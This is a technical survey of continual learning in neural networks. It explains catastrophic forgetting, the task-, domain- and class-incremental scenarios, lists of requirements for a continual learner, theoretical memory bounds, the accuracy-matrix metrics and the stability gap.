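# Continual Learning Without Catastrophic Forgetting: Requirements, Causes of Forgetting, and Architectures Built to Avoid It

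## What it means to learn from a changing stream of data

Continual learning, which some researchers call lifelong or incremental learning, is a branch of machine learning that studies how a system can keep learning from data that changes over time without losing what it learned earlier. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define it as learning incrementally from a non-stationary (changing) stream of data, where new knowledge has to add to the old instead of overwriting it.

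People routinely learn new skills without losing old ones; a pianist who takes up the violin can still play the piano. Artificial neural networks, the technology behind current image classifiers and language models, are much worse at this. If an engineer continues training a network on new material alone, its performance on the old material usually collapses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies commonly avoid the problem by retraining the network from scratch on old and new data together, but this takes a lot of computation. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Continual Learning* that some large models already took more than 10,000 GPU days to train, where a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day.

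### Gradient descent and the shuffled batch

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights (or parameters) are the adjustable numbers in them. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits takes in a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with one number for each pixel's brightness. It outputs ten numbers, one for each digit, which a final step converts into probabilities.

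The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope and repeats this until the loss stops falling.

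For $m$ training examples with losses $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and weights $\theta$, the aim is to make the average loss small:

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\theta)$$

Computing the gradient over all $m$ examples for every step would be far too slow, so in practice each step uses a small batch $B$ of examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla f_i(\theta)$$

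Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An epoch is one full pass through the data. Most systems shuffle all the examples before each epoch and then read them in that order (Xu, Qiu et al., 2022, *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle*).

The second formula uses only the examples in the batch, so a step lowers the loss on those examples without regard to any others. This does little harm if the batch is a random sample, because whatever improves the sample tends to improve the whole collection. The usual justification is that the expected gradient of a random batch equals the gradient over all the data, but this equality holds only on average. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) measured the gradient accumulated over a single epoch and attributes most of its size to the accidental order of the examples, an effect that cancels out over many epochs.

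Training can fail completely if the data isn't shuffled. Xu and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, sorted by class. Its accuracy ended close to 0%, but shuffling the pictures once beforehand was enough for it to train normally. Two text classifiers trained on customer reviews in five classes, also sorted by class, reached about 20% accuracy, which is what guessing would achieve.

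Huang, Pu and Johansson (2026), in *Muon Attains $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon^{-3})$ Iteration Complexity under Shuffling*, compared data orders on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They split the images into 600 batches of 100 and used the batches in the same order in every epoch. The final training loss was 0.105 with randomly composed batches and 2.265 with the images sorted by digit. Their optimiser, Muon, is a variant of gradient descent in which each step follows a running average of recent gradients, here roughly the last ten. In the sorted data, each digit fills about sixty batches in a row, so the average usually covered a single digit. When they visited the same single-digit batches in random order, the loss fell to about 0.145. When they instead kept the sorted order and lengthened the average to around a hundred batches, enough to span more than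 one digit, the loss fell to 0.352, compared with 0.060 for randomly composed batches with the same longer average. It seems that gradient descent can cope with unbalanced batches as long as the rest of the data follows soon.

In all of these experiments the training came back to every class in each epoch. A changing stream may never come back.

### The digits in order

The standard toy example of continual learning divides the ten digits in MNIST into five pairs. The network trains on images of 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. While it trains on one pair, it has no access to the others. At the end, it has to classify test images of all ten digits.

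The stream is the data in the order they arrive. A task is a portion of the stream with its own kind of data and its own problem to solve, here one pair of digits. A task boundary is the moment the stream switches from one task to the next, for example from the last 1 to the first 2. Only some learners receive a signal at the boundary, which matters because many methods perform a special operation then, such as saving a copy of the network.

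Real streams often have no sharp boundaries. The share of 0s and 1s might shrink gradually while the share of 2s and 3s grows. One can describe both cases by saying that an example arriving at time $t$ comes from a mixture

$$\sum_k \pi_k(t)\, \mathcal{D}_k$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the data distribution of task $k$ and $\pi_k(t)$ is its share at that time. With sharp boundaries, one share is 1 and all the others are 0. With gradual change, several are above zero at once, and researchers speak of task-free continual learning.

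Streams also differ in whether their images are labelled. In a labelled stream, each image comes with the correct answer. In an unlabelled stream, the learner receives only the images and has to find structure in them, for instance by grouping similar ones or predicting one part of an image from another.

Settings also differ in how often the learner may look at each example. In the usual digit experiment, the network takes 2,000 steps on each pair of digits with batches of 128 images, or about twenty passes through that pair's data. In a single-pass setting, also called online learning, it sees each example once, on arrival. Papers do not always apply this definition strictly. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) counts a setting as online if data arrive in small batches, and allows a few training steps on each.

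Finally, we need to consider two parts of the network separately, because forgetting can occur in either one. The encoder is every layer before the last. In a typical digit network, it turns the 784 pixel values of an image into 400 numbers called features, which together form the image's representation (or embedding). The output layer then computes a score for each digit from these features. For example, the encoder may still produce features that separate 0 from 1 after the output layer has stopped using them correctly.

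Cossu and colleagues report that a network trained in the ordinary way on this stream ends up predicting only the most recent pair of digits, with almost zero accuracy on the earlier ones. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) reports a final accuracy of 19.89% over all ten digits, which is about the most a network can reach if it labels every image an 8 or a 9. The same network reached 98.17% when it trained on all the digits together, so the failure comes from the order of the data and not from a lack of capacity.

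### Three versions of the problem

The difficulty of the digit stream depends on what the network has to answer at test time and whether it is told which task an image belongs to. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias use these two conditions to distinguish three scenarios. The table gives the average accuracy on the digits in each scenario, first for a network trained on each new pair alone, then for one trained on all the pairs at once.

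| Scenario | Question about a test image | New data only | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This is a 2 or a 3. Which is it? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this digit even or odd? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The pairs in these experiments were random and changed from run to run, so the even-or-odd question was really the one van de Ven and Tolias (2019) posed in *Three scenarios for continual learning*: is this the first or the second class of its task?

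In task-incremental learning, the network always knows which pair it is dealing with, so it can have separate output units for each pair. Training on 8 and 9 then doesn't change the output units for 0 and 1, though it still changes the shared encoder. Giving each pair its own small network rules out forgetting altogether, and this option scored 99.57% in the 2022 experiments. Preventing forgetting is therefore easy in this scenario, and the harder part is making what the network learns on one task useful for another.

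In domain-incremental learning, the problem stays the same while the inputs change. The network has two output units, for even and odd, and must learn to classify new digits without forgetting the earlier ones. It can do this without being given the pair each image comes from. Guessing would score 50%, so the 60.1% in the table shows that the network retained little of what it had learned earlier.

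Class-incremental learning is the hardest of the three. The network has to tell apart all the classes it has seen so far without being told which task an image comes from, so it must work out both which pair the image belongs to and which member of the pair it is. Because a 1 and a 2 never appear in the same task, training never requires the network to tell them apart. A learner that perfectly kept its ability to separate 0 from 1, and then learned to separate 2 from 3, could still confuse a 1 with a 2. The learner therefore has to compare classes across tasks as well as protect old skills.

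"Task-incremental" describes what the network knows at test time. The name can be misleading because data can arrive task by task in all three scenarios.

### Two reference points

The two columns of the table are the reference points for nearly every comparison in the field. Training on the new data alone, which papers also call fine-tuning or naive sequential training, is the lower one, and joint training on all the data is the upper one. They are also the two obvious options for a practitioner. Verwimp and colleagues describe the goal of continual learning as a better trade-off between performance and resource use than either offers, since the first tends to cause forgetting and the second uses a great deal of computation and memory.

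The upper reference can itself be low, because it is the score of a particular network under joint training. On a harder test with 100 classes of small colour photographs, split into ten tasks, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias reported class-incremental scores of 7.7% for training on new data only and 49.8% for joint training, so a method that reached 40% would be doing well. The lower reference can make new methods look better than they are. In the task-incremental scenario, most methods in that study beat it comfortably but still did worse than the small separate networks.

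Joint training is also the right target only if the old data are still correct. If the labels for 6 and 9 were swapped halfway through the stream, training on both halves together would teach the network contradictory answers, and forgetting the old labels would be an improvement. Cossu and colleagues call this real drift. In virtual drift, new kinds of input appear but the old answers stay valid. Most continual learning research has been on virtual drift, and the digit stream is an example of it.

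A learner can fall short of joint training even when it forgets nothing. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split image collections at random into four chunks with the same mix of classes. They trained an encoder on one chunk after another and saved a copy after each, so nothing it had learned at any stage could be lost. They then joined the features from all the saved copies and trained a new linear output layer on them, a test known as a linear probe. The combined copies consistently scored below an encoder that had trained, at every stage, on all the data so far, both with labelled training and with two methods that use no labels.

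Their explanation is that some useful features only emerge when a network sees examples from different chunks side by side. A set of saved copies is not quite the same as a single network with perfect memory, which could combine what it learned at different stages, but the difference was minor in their tests. They do not claim that the effect is as large as catastrophic forgetting in general, and their experiments used image models of moderate size. Still, the gap between a continual learner and joint training should not be read as a measure of forgetting alone.

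### Stability and plasticity

Stability is the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to learn new things. The tension between them is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. At one extreme, a network whose weights are frozen after the first task in the digit stream can always tell a 0 from a 1 but will never recognise a 2. At the other, a network whose weights change freely with each new pair learns 8 and 9 but forgets the earlier digits. Both networks would score about 20% over all ten digits.

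Most applications need something in between, though their needs differ. Streaming machine learning, a neighbouring field that deals with live data such as sensor readings, prioritizes fast adaptation. Its methods aim for accuracy on current data and relearn an old pattern if it returns.

The extremes are also less clear-cut in practice than in the thought experiment. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that stability is compatible with change, since further learning can make an old skill more secure. Letting the weights move freely does not guarantee plasticity either, because a network that keeps training on new data may gradually become worse at learning, a problem known as loss of plasticity.

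Researchers have developed four main responses to the dilemma. Replay mixes stored or generated old examples into the training on new ones, so that each batch is more like a random sample of all the data. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights or outputs that matter for earlier tasks. Clustering methods store a typical vector, or centroid, for each group of similar inputs, and a new input changes only the centroids closest to it. Modular networks put new knowledge into separate groups of parameters and keep the old groups fixed.

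## What a continual learner is asked to do

Replay, regularisation, clustering and modular networks each involve trade-offs, so comparing them requires some agreement on what a continual learner should do. Researchers have written several lists of desirable properties, called desiderata.

### Six lists

*A neuro-inspired architecture for unsupervised continual learning* (Dovrolis, 2018) lists five properties a continual learner should have: it learns online, transfers knowledge between tasks, resists catastrophic forgetting, stays within a bounded size and works without direct access to earlier data. Later lists are longer. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) has ten items, and *Continual Lifelong Learning in Natural Language Processing* (Biesialska, Biesialska and Costa-jussà, 2020) has six. Lesort's doctoral thesis, *Continual Learning: Tackling Catastrophic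 Forgetting in Deep Neural Networks with Replay Processes* (2020), collects eleven popular ones. Kudithipudi and colleagues (2022), as reported by van de Ven and colleagues, list five features besides avoiding forgetting. The newest list, from October 2026, is the set of ten in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, which concerns agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards.

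All six lists include four requirements in some form: learning quickly from new data, transferring knowledge, keeping earlier abilities, and staying within a resource limit. The table shows what else each list contains.

| List | Items | Requirements beyond the shared four |
|---|---|---|
| Dovrolis | 5 | No direct access to earlier data |
| De Lange and colleagues | 10 | No task boundaries; no task label at test time; use of unlabelled data; not tied to one type of problem; improvement when a task returns; graceful forgetting |
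| Biesialska and colleagues | 6 | No task boundaries |
| Lesort | 11 | No storage of raw data; detecting changes in the data; graceful forgetting; learning from few examples; transfer to other settings; best final performance; reproducible results |
| Kudithipudi and colleagues | 6 | No reliance on task labels; tolerance of noisy data |
| *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* | 10 | No task boundaries; no resets to a starting state; six items on how an agent observes, computes, remembers, predicts, weighs outcomes and plans |

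The lists differ partly in scope and partly in how finely they divide the same concerns. Biesialska and colleagues noted that systems at the time often relaxed at least one of their six properties, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* found no published evaluation of a single agent with all ten of the properties it lists.

Lesort doubted that most of the popular items were goals at all. Few people would want transfer, for example, if it didn't raise accuracy or shorten training. Lesort reduced the eleven to three: the best possible final performance, algorithms that fit practical limits on memory, power and time, and reproducible results. These are the goals of machine learning in general, and continual learning differs only in its assumption about the data. The longer lists are still useful for comparing methods, because each item excludes a particular shortcut.

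### What each requirement rules out

Online learning has no separate training stage, and in its strict form the learner sees each example only once. The practical reason is to avoid delay, since a robot that gathers data all day and trains overnight cannot adjust to a room it has just entered. Biesialska and colleagues found that most methods fell short of this requirement because they still trained on shuffled batches, often with several passes over the data. De Lange and colleagues also relaxed the requirement when they compared eleven methods, giving each method all the data for a task at once and training it until it stopped improving.

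A continual learner is expected to transfer what it learns between tasks in both directions. In forward transfer, earlier learning helps with a later task, which is impossible if the learner trains a new network from scratch for each task. In backward transfer, later learning changes performance on an earlier task, ideally for the better, and a learner that freezes everything it already has cannot improve this way. Transfer reduces the number of examples a learner needs, which matters when people have to label them by hand. Van de Ven and colleagues describe positive backward transfer as especially hard to achieve with neural networks.

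A continual learner must resist forgetting, so it can't just keep training on whatever data arrives. Verwimp and colleagues give the example of a language model that Lazaridou and colleagues trained on news from 1969 to 2017. Updating it on articles from 2018 and 2019 lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10% on those years. But perplexity rose by 5% on the earlier years, so the update made the model worse when all years are weighted equally.

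Not all forgetting is a failure, however. Facts go out of date, and European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* therefore counts a decline as a failure of stability only if new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful. An agent may also keep an old skill intact but perform badly because it cannot tell when the skill applies. The remedy in that case is to improve how the agent recognizes the situation, since better memory would not help.

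A limit on resources rules out both keeping every example and adding a network for every task. The same paper distinguishes storage (retained data), model capacity (parameters) and computation, and a learner can respect one limit while breaking another. De Lange and colleagues worked out the additional storage that each of their eleven methods needs. Elastic weight consolidation, a regularisation method, stores two sets of numbers the size of the network, however many tasks it has seen. Gradient episodic memory, a replay method, stores one such set for every task, as well as old examples. Phones and household robots have a fixed amount of memory, so a method whose storage grows with the stream will eventually stop working on them.

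The ban on old data, usually imposed for privacy, rules out ordinary replay. Verwimp and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that sent pictures from people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for labelling and further training. Old data may also be unavailable, as when a company buys a trained model without receiving its training data. This requirement is different from a memory limit, since a hundred photographs of someone's bedroom take up little space but may still be unacceptable to keep.

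Lesort warned against applying the ban on storing raw data to all continual learning. Some researchers justify the ban by pointing out that animals do not store raw data, but Lesort replied that aeroplanes work well without copying birds. It seems best to treat the ban as a condition of certain applications.

The last requirement, learning without task boundaries, rules out methods that perform a special operation at each task switch, and often those that need a task label to choose the right part of the network. A robot that moves from the kitchen to the garden, for example, receives no signal that a switch has occurred. Van de Ven and colleagues note that "task agnostic" has several meanings, and a method can satisfy one and fail the others. The learner may lack the task label at test time, lack it during training, receive no notice of a switch, or face a stream with no separate tasks at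 all.

Researchers disagree about how strict to be. Lesort considered task labels during training helpful and easy to provide, and worried that a learner without them would misinterpret its data. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* excludes them but lets the agent detect changes. It also lets a person instruct the agent, as long as the instructions describe a desired outcome and don't reveal a predefined task. The choice can decide the result of an experiment. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding about prompt tuning, which learns a few additional inputs for a pretrained model. Continual versions of this method collapsed when researchers split the stream so that each task contained a single class.

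### Why the requirements conflict

A learner can avoid forgetting by storing all its data and retraining on all of it, but its storage grows with the stream and its computation grows faster. With ten equal tasks, retraining from scratch after each one takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of work, compared with 10 units for training on each task once. A frozen learner needs almost no resources to maintain, but it learns nothing new. Training a separate network for each task avoids repeated retraining and still allows new learning, but the total size of the networks grows with the number of tasks.

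A learner that keeps no old data cannot test whether it has forgotten its old tasks. Many studies avoid this problem during development by tuning the strength of protection against forgetting on held-out data from every task, which a real continual learner would not have. De Lange and colleagues proposed a procedure that uses only data from the current task. It first trains a copy of the network with no protection to find the best accuracy the new task allows. It then starts again with the strongest protection and weakens it step by step until accuracy on the new task comes within a set margin of that best. The procedure still does not measure how much the learner has forgotten.

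The limit on memory is the hardest requirement to reconcile with an endless stream. A learner that may store 2,500 images can keep 25 per class if there are 100 classes, which is a small but usable sample. With 1,000 classes it can keep an average of 2.5, and with 10,000 at least three quarters of the classes have no stored image. Storing smaller images or cluster centroids only postpones the problem. The weights also hold information, but their number is fixed too. A store of fixed size can hold only a fixed amount of information, so if the stream keeps bringing unrelated things to remember, the learner must eventually lose some of them.

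Several lists therefore include graceful forgetting, which means losing the less important things gradually instead of everything at once. Dovrolis treated it as a consequence of bounded size. In Dovrolis's proposed clustering architecture, centroids that receive no new examples of their own kind slowly drift towards newer inputs, which Dovrolis compared to gradually forgetting what one's children looked like ten years earlier. De Lange and colleagues instead described graceful forgetting as the selective forgetting of trivial information.

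These two versions can conflict, because information that is rarely needed is not always trivial. A factory robot may go years without using its emergency procedure, and a rule that discards the oldest information would delete it. To forget well, a learner has to predict what it will need, which Lesort considered almost impossible in practice. How much forgetting is acceptable also depends on the use. Lesort gives the example of a gift-wrapping robot that meets new shapes every year and is allowed to lose some old skills if its overall performance improves. Another example is a company that adds classes to a classifier it bought. The company has very limited access to the original data, so anything the classifier forgets is permanently lost.

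### Limits in theory

Two theoretical papers examine how much a learner would need in order to forget nothing. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, start from a simple picture. For each task $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of all weight settings that perform well enough on that task, for instance by keeping the average loss below some threshold. A learner that has forgotten nothing after $t$ tasks must have weights that lie in all of these sets at once:

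$$\theta_t \in S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_t$$

Their main practical result is that such a learner needs what they call perfect memory. Suppose that weight settings A and B both solve the first task, and the learner keeps A and discards everything else. If B also solves the second task and A does not, B is the right choice, but the learner can no longer distinguish it from a setting C that solves only the second task. To be safe against every possible second task, the learner has to remember at least one setting from each group of still-acceptable settings that perform identically on every possible task. It doesn't have to store every image, but it can't lose anything from the old data that could matter later.

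They use this to explain why replay had outperformed regularisation in earlier comparisons. With stored examples, the learner can work out approximately which settings still suit the old tasks. Regularisation typically keeps one old solution and makes an assumption about the settings around it.

Their other result is that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They argue that finding a point common to several sets is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, which they say is hard even for flat-sided shapes called polytopes. Their example is a linear model that must predict every training value to within a fixed error. Each training example gives two linear inequalities that the weights must satisfy, and together these form a polytope. This example is not convincing on its own,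 because a learner that had kept all the inequalities could find a common solution by linear programming, which has polynomial-time algorithms. In the linear case, at least, the obstacle seems to be memory more than computation.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, calculated how the memory must grow. In their model, a learner meets $k$ tasks in order and may draw as many examples from the current task as it likes, but it can carry only a limited number of bits forward. At the end it must have an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every task, with high probability. They proved that for some families of problems a learner that sees the tasks once needs memory of at least the order of

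$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. Here $b$ is the number of bits in one input, and $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how rich the family of possible rules is. This is roughly the cost of storing a training sample for every task, since learning one task takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. In their words, there is no "quantity discount". A hundred tasks need about a hundred times the memory of one.

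The proof models the stream of tasks as a game with three players. Alice holds the early tasks and sends a message to Bob. Bob holds the last task and sends a message to Charlie, who must answer a test question. The messages stand for the learner's memory. Alice doesn't know which of her many items the question will be about, so a short message will probably omit the one that matters. Bob would then have to send Charlie a very long message.

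The result changes if the learner can go through the whole sequence several times. In Chen and colleagues' method, the main factor, $k/\varepsilon$, shrinks to $(k/\varepsilon)^{2/c}$ for $c$ passes. With 100 tasks and an allowed error of 10%, the factor is 1,000 for one pass and 10 for six, ignoring a further term that depends on $c$ and the logarithm of $k/\varepsilon$. They point out that robots and self-driving cars often return to similar surroundings, so repeated passes are more realistic than they sound. They also take the result as a sign that replay is promising.

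Both papers concern the worst case. Knoblauch and colleagues place almost no restriction on which tasks may come next, and Chen and colleagues construct a difficult family of problems. Real tasks often share structure, so a learner that recognises faces can reuse much of what it knows to recognise animals. The theorems rule out a general guarantee of remembering everything with limited resources, but methods may still work well on related tasks.

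### Tight memory or scarce computation

Researchers also disagree about which of a continual learner's resources to limit. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 continual learning papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited the number of stored examples, and most stored no raw examples. More than half never mentioned how much computation their methods required.

Verwimp and colleagues argue that this emphasis doesn't match many practical problems. A company that retrains its model when new data arrive usually still has the old data, and training is the expensive part. The same is true of model editing, where an engineer corrects a few wrong answers without changing the rest. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) argues that severe limits on stored examples are often unrealistic. It reports that when memory is plentiful, even simple replay performs well with much less computation,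 and keeping the network able to learn matters as much as preventing forgetting.

Other researchers think that evaluations are still too generous with memory. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) calculates that 20,000 stored ImageNet images take up about 3 GB. The network in that comparison, ResNet-18, has around 11.6 million parameters, or about 46 MB at four bytes each, so the images take up some 65 times as much space as the model. The paper argues that it is unfair to compare methods that store images with methods that don't. *LibContinual* (2025) also criticizes standard evaluations for defining memory use loosely, and it converts stored images, copies of earlier models and added parameters into a single total in megabytes.

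This is compatible with the count by Verwimp and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict because that count found limits on storage almost everywhere. Most papers limit the number of stored examples, which is easy to count, but many don't limit other uses of memory. A method can store no images and still keep a copy of the network for every task.

Small devices are also short of memory and computation, so a learner running on one has to use both sparingly. Verwimp and colleagues cite an estimate that on the smallest devices, reading and writing to memory can take up to about 99% of the energy budget. In a data centre with a large archive, computation is usually the tighter limit, unless the law or a contract forbids keeping the data.

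Some studies now limit both training and storage. *A Good Start Matters* (2025) allows a network 600 or 1,200 training steps and 24,000 or 192,000 stored images (0.8% or 6.4% of a collection of three million). *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* recommends explicit limits on storage, model capacity and computation together. The limits must be tight enough to force the learner to reuse, compress or discard something, because a large enough fixed model can hide the problem for the length of an experiment. The paper suggests varying both the number of problems and the size of the budget, and checking whether the learner keeps its old abilities and continues to learn as the limits start to constrain it.

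## How forgetting and transfer are measured

Researchers measure forgetting by testing a learner on old tasks at several points in the stream and comparing the scores. Most papers run these tests after the learner trains on each task and summarize the results in two or three numbers.

### The accuracy matrix

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced what became the standard way to record these scores. Each of the $T$ tasks has its own test set, and after finishing each task the learner is tested on all $T$ sets, including those for tasks it hasn't reached yet. The results form a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Each column therefore shows how accuracy on one task changes over the course of training.

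Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

Backward transfer compares each task's final score with its score right after the learner trained on it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Forward transfer compares the score on a task just before its training starts with $\bar{b}_i$, the score of an untrained network on that task:

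$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left(R_{i-1,i} - \bar{b}_i\right)$$

Suppose a learner goes through three tasks, and an untrained network scores 0.10 on each.

| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After task 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| After task 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The average accuracy is (0.50 + 0.80 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.74. Accuracy fell by 0.45 on task 1 and by 0.10 on task 2, so backward transfer, the average change, is −0.275. Before the network was trained on each of them, its accuracy on tasks 2 and 3 was 0.10 and 0.20 higher than the untrained network's, so forward transfer is the average of the two, 0.15. Negative backward transfer is forgetting, and many papers report it with the sign reversed, as a forgetting score of 0.275.

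### What the three numbers leave out

Average accuracy doesn't show how accuracy varies across tasks. The learner in the example is good at its newest task and poor at its oldest, but a learner that scored 0.74 on all three would have the same average. In the class-incremental scenario, the average also tends to fall as new classes arrive, because telling ten classes apart is harder than telling two apart. This happens even under joint training, so the average is hard to interpret without the joint-training score for comparison.

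The same problem affects backward transfer. In the digit stream, the network chooses between 0 and 1 in the first test and among ten digits in the last. Some of the decline in accuracy comes from the larger number of choices and would occur even in a network that had forgotten nothing.

A learner can also score well on backward transfer despite learning badly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Continual Learning from Cognitive Perspectives*, point out that a model with very low accuracy can have an excellent forgetting score, since it has little to forget. A learner that scored 0.30 on every task right after training on it and again at the end would have a backward transfer of zero. That is a better score than the learner in the example gets, even though the learner in the example is far more useful.

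Forward transfer, as defined above, measures only how well the learner does on a task before seeing any examples of it. A network that has trained only on 0 and 1 practically never answers "2", so it scores about zero on the next pair of digits, worse than an untrained network that guesses. Its encoder may still have learned to detect strokes and curves that would help it learn the new digits faster. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected no significant positive forward transfer when the learner knows nothing about a new task except its number.

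Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, therefore measured how fast a learner improves during training. They average its success rate over the whole training period of task $i$ and call this $\text{AUC}_i$, the area under its learning curve. They do the same for a fresh learner that trains on this task alone, which gives $\text{AUC}_i^b$. Forward transfer is then

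$$\text{FT}_i = \frac{\text{AUC}_i - \text{AUC}_i^b}{1 - \text{AUC}_i^b}$$

If the fresh learner averages 0.6 and the experienced one 0.7, the result is (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible improvement. Two papers that both report "forward transfer" may have measured different things.

### Testing on the next example

The accuracy matrix requires task boundaries and a test set for every task, and many realistic streams have neither. Researchers can use the stream itself as the test instead. The learner predicts the label of each new example, and only then receives the correct answer and trains on it. Online accuracy is the share of these predictions that were right:

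$$A_{\text{online}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f_{t-1}(x_t) = y_t\right]$$

Here $f_{t-1}$ is the model after the first $t-1$ examples, and the term in the sum is 1 if the prediction matches the label $y_t$ and 0 otherwise. In practice, the learner usually predicts a small batch at a time.

This test is fair in one respect, because the model has never trained on the example it has to label. But it measures only how well the model handles current data, and covers old tasks only if they return. It is also unreliable when neighbouring examples tend to have the same label. If someone uploads twenty photographs of a dog, then twenty of a bridge, and so on, a program that always repeats the last correct label will be right 19 times out of 20 without using the photographs. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) describes this pattern in real data, where images of one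 category arrive in bursts and a model can fit the labels without using the images.

*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) proposes near-future accuracy as a remedy. The learner still trains on example $t$, but it is tested on a later example, just far enough ahead that the label no longer correlates with those it has just seen. In the photograph example, that gap would be about twenty pictures. Some methods had seemed to adapt very well under online accuracy while retaining little, and this discrepancy disappeared under near-future accuracy. Online accuracy is still used, however. *DuoCL* (2026), for example, reports it month by month on CLOC, a large collection of dated photographs that a model has to place on a map.

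### The stability gap

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato noted that their matrix could have many more rows than tasks, up to one for every example in the stream. Each column would then be a learning curve for one task. Few researchers tested their models this often until De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested after every training step in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*. They found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply just after a task switch and then partly recovers, which they called the stability gap. Tests at the end of each task miss it because most of the recovery has happened by then.

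One experiment split 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks. The network trained with experience replay from a small store of old examples, and its final average accuracy was 32.9%. For each earlier task, the researchers also recorded the lowest accuracy at any step after the network had finished learning it. These minimums averaged 0.5%, so accuracy on each earlier task had fallen almost to zero at some point. When the researchers tested only every 1,000 steps, the average minimum was 3.6%, because the tests missed the lowest accuracies.

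The gap grows when consecutive tasks are less alike. In another experiment, the network learned three copies of the MNIST digits, each rotated further than the last. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered the final average accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and the average minimum accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%. For a system that has to work while it learns, such as a robot, the minimum matters more than the final average.

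De Lange and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the gradient into two parts:

$$g = \alpha\, g_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{old}}$$

The plasticity part, $g_{\text{new}}$, improves performance on the new task, the stability part, $g_{\text{old}}$, protects performance on the old ones, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. When a new task begins, the network has just fit its stored old examples, so their loss is near its minimum and their gradient is close to zero. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new task's gradient. As these updates damage performance on the old tasks, the loss on the stored examples rises, their gradient grows, and the network relearns the old tasks. Regularisation has the same weakness, because a penalty for moving away from the old weights has zero gradient until the weights have moved. In experiments, both replay and regularisation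 methods showed the stability gap.

Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found the same drop even without the limit of a small store of old examples, in a network that trained, at each stage, on all the data from every task so far. They concluded that better replay alone cannot remove the gap, and that the problem lies in the path the weights take during training. Earlier research had found that a straight line with low loss on the old task often connects the old weights to weights that work well for both tasks, but gradient descent seems to take a detour through worse weights. Hess and colleagues tried to prevent this by adjusting any step that would raise the loss on old examples, but saw no clear and consistent benefit.

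*Chunking* (2023) found that the gap also appears without a change of task. When the learner received a dataset in random portions with the same mix of classes, its accuracy still tended to drop at the start of each portion. The paper suggests that the network overfits the portion it is working on. A change of task makes the gap worse, as the rotated digits show.

The most recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole. The three tasks had the same physics and rewards, but each transformed the agent's four input numbers differently. Although every update drew equally on experience from all the tasks so far, all four learning algorithms showed a sharp drop on an old task after at least one switch. They also measured average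 performance along a straight line between the network's weights before and after each new task. For two of the algorithms, it stayed high along this line but dipped during actual training, which supports the idea of a detour. For the other two, it fell along the line as well.

Several newer methods shrink the gap by making the switch gentler. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) raises the weight of new examples gradually from zero. *STABLE* (2026) describes an optimiser that pulls the weights back more strongly just after a switch.

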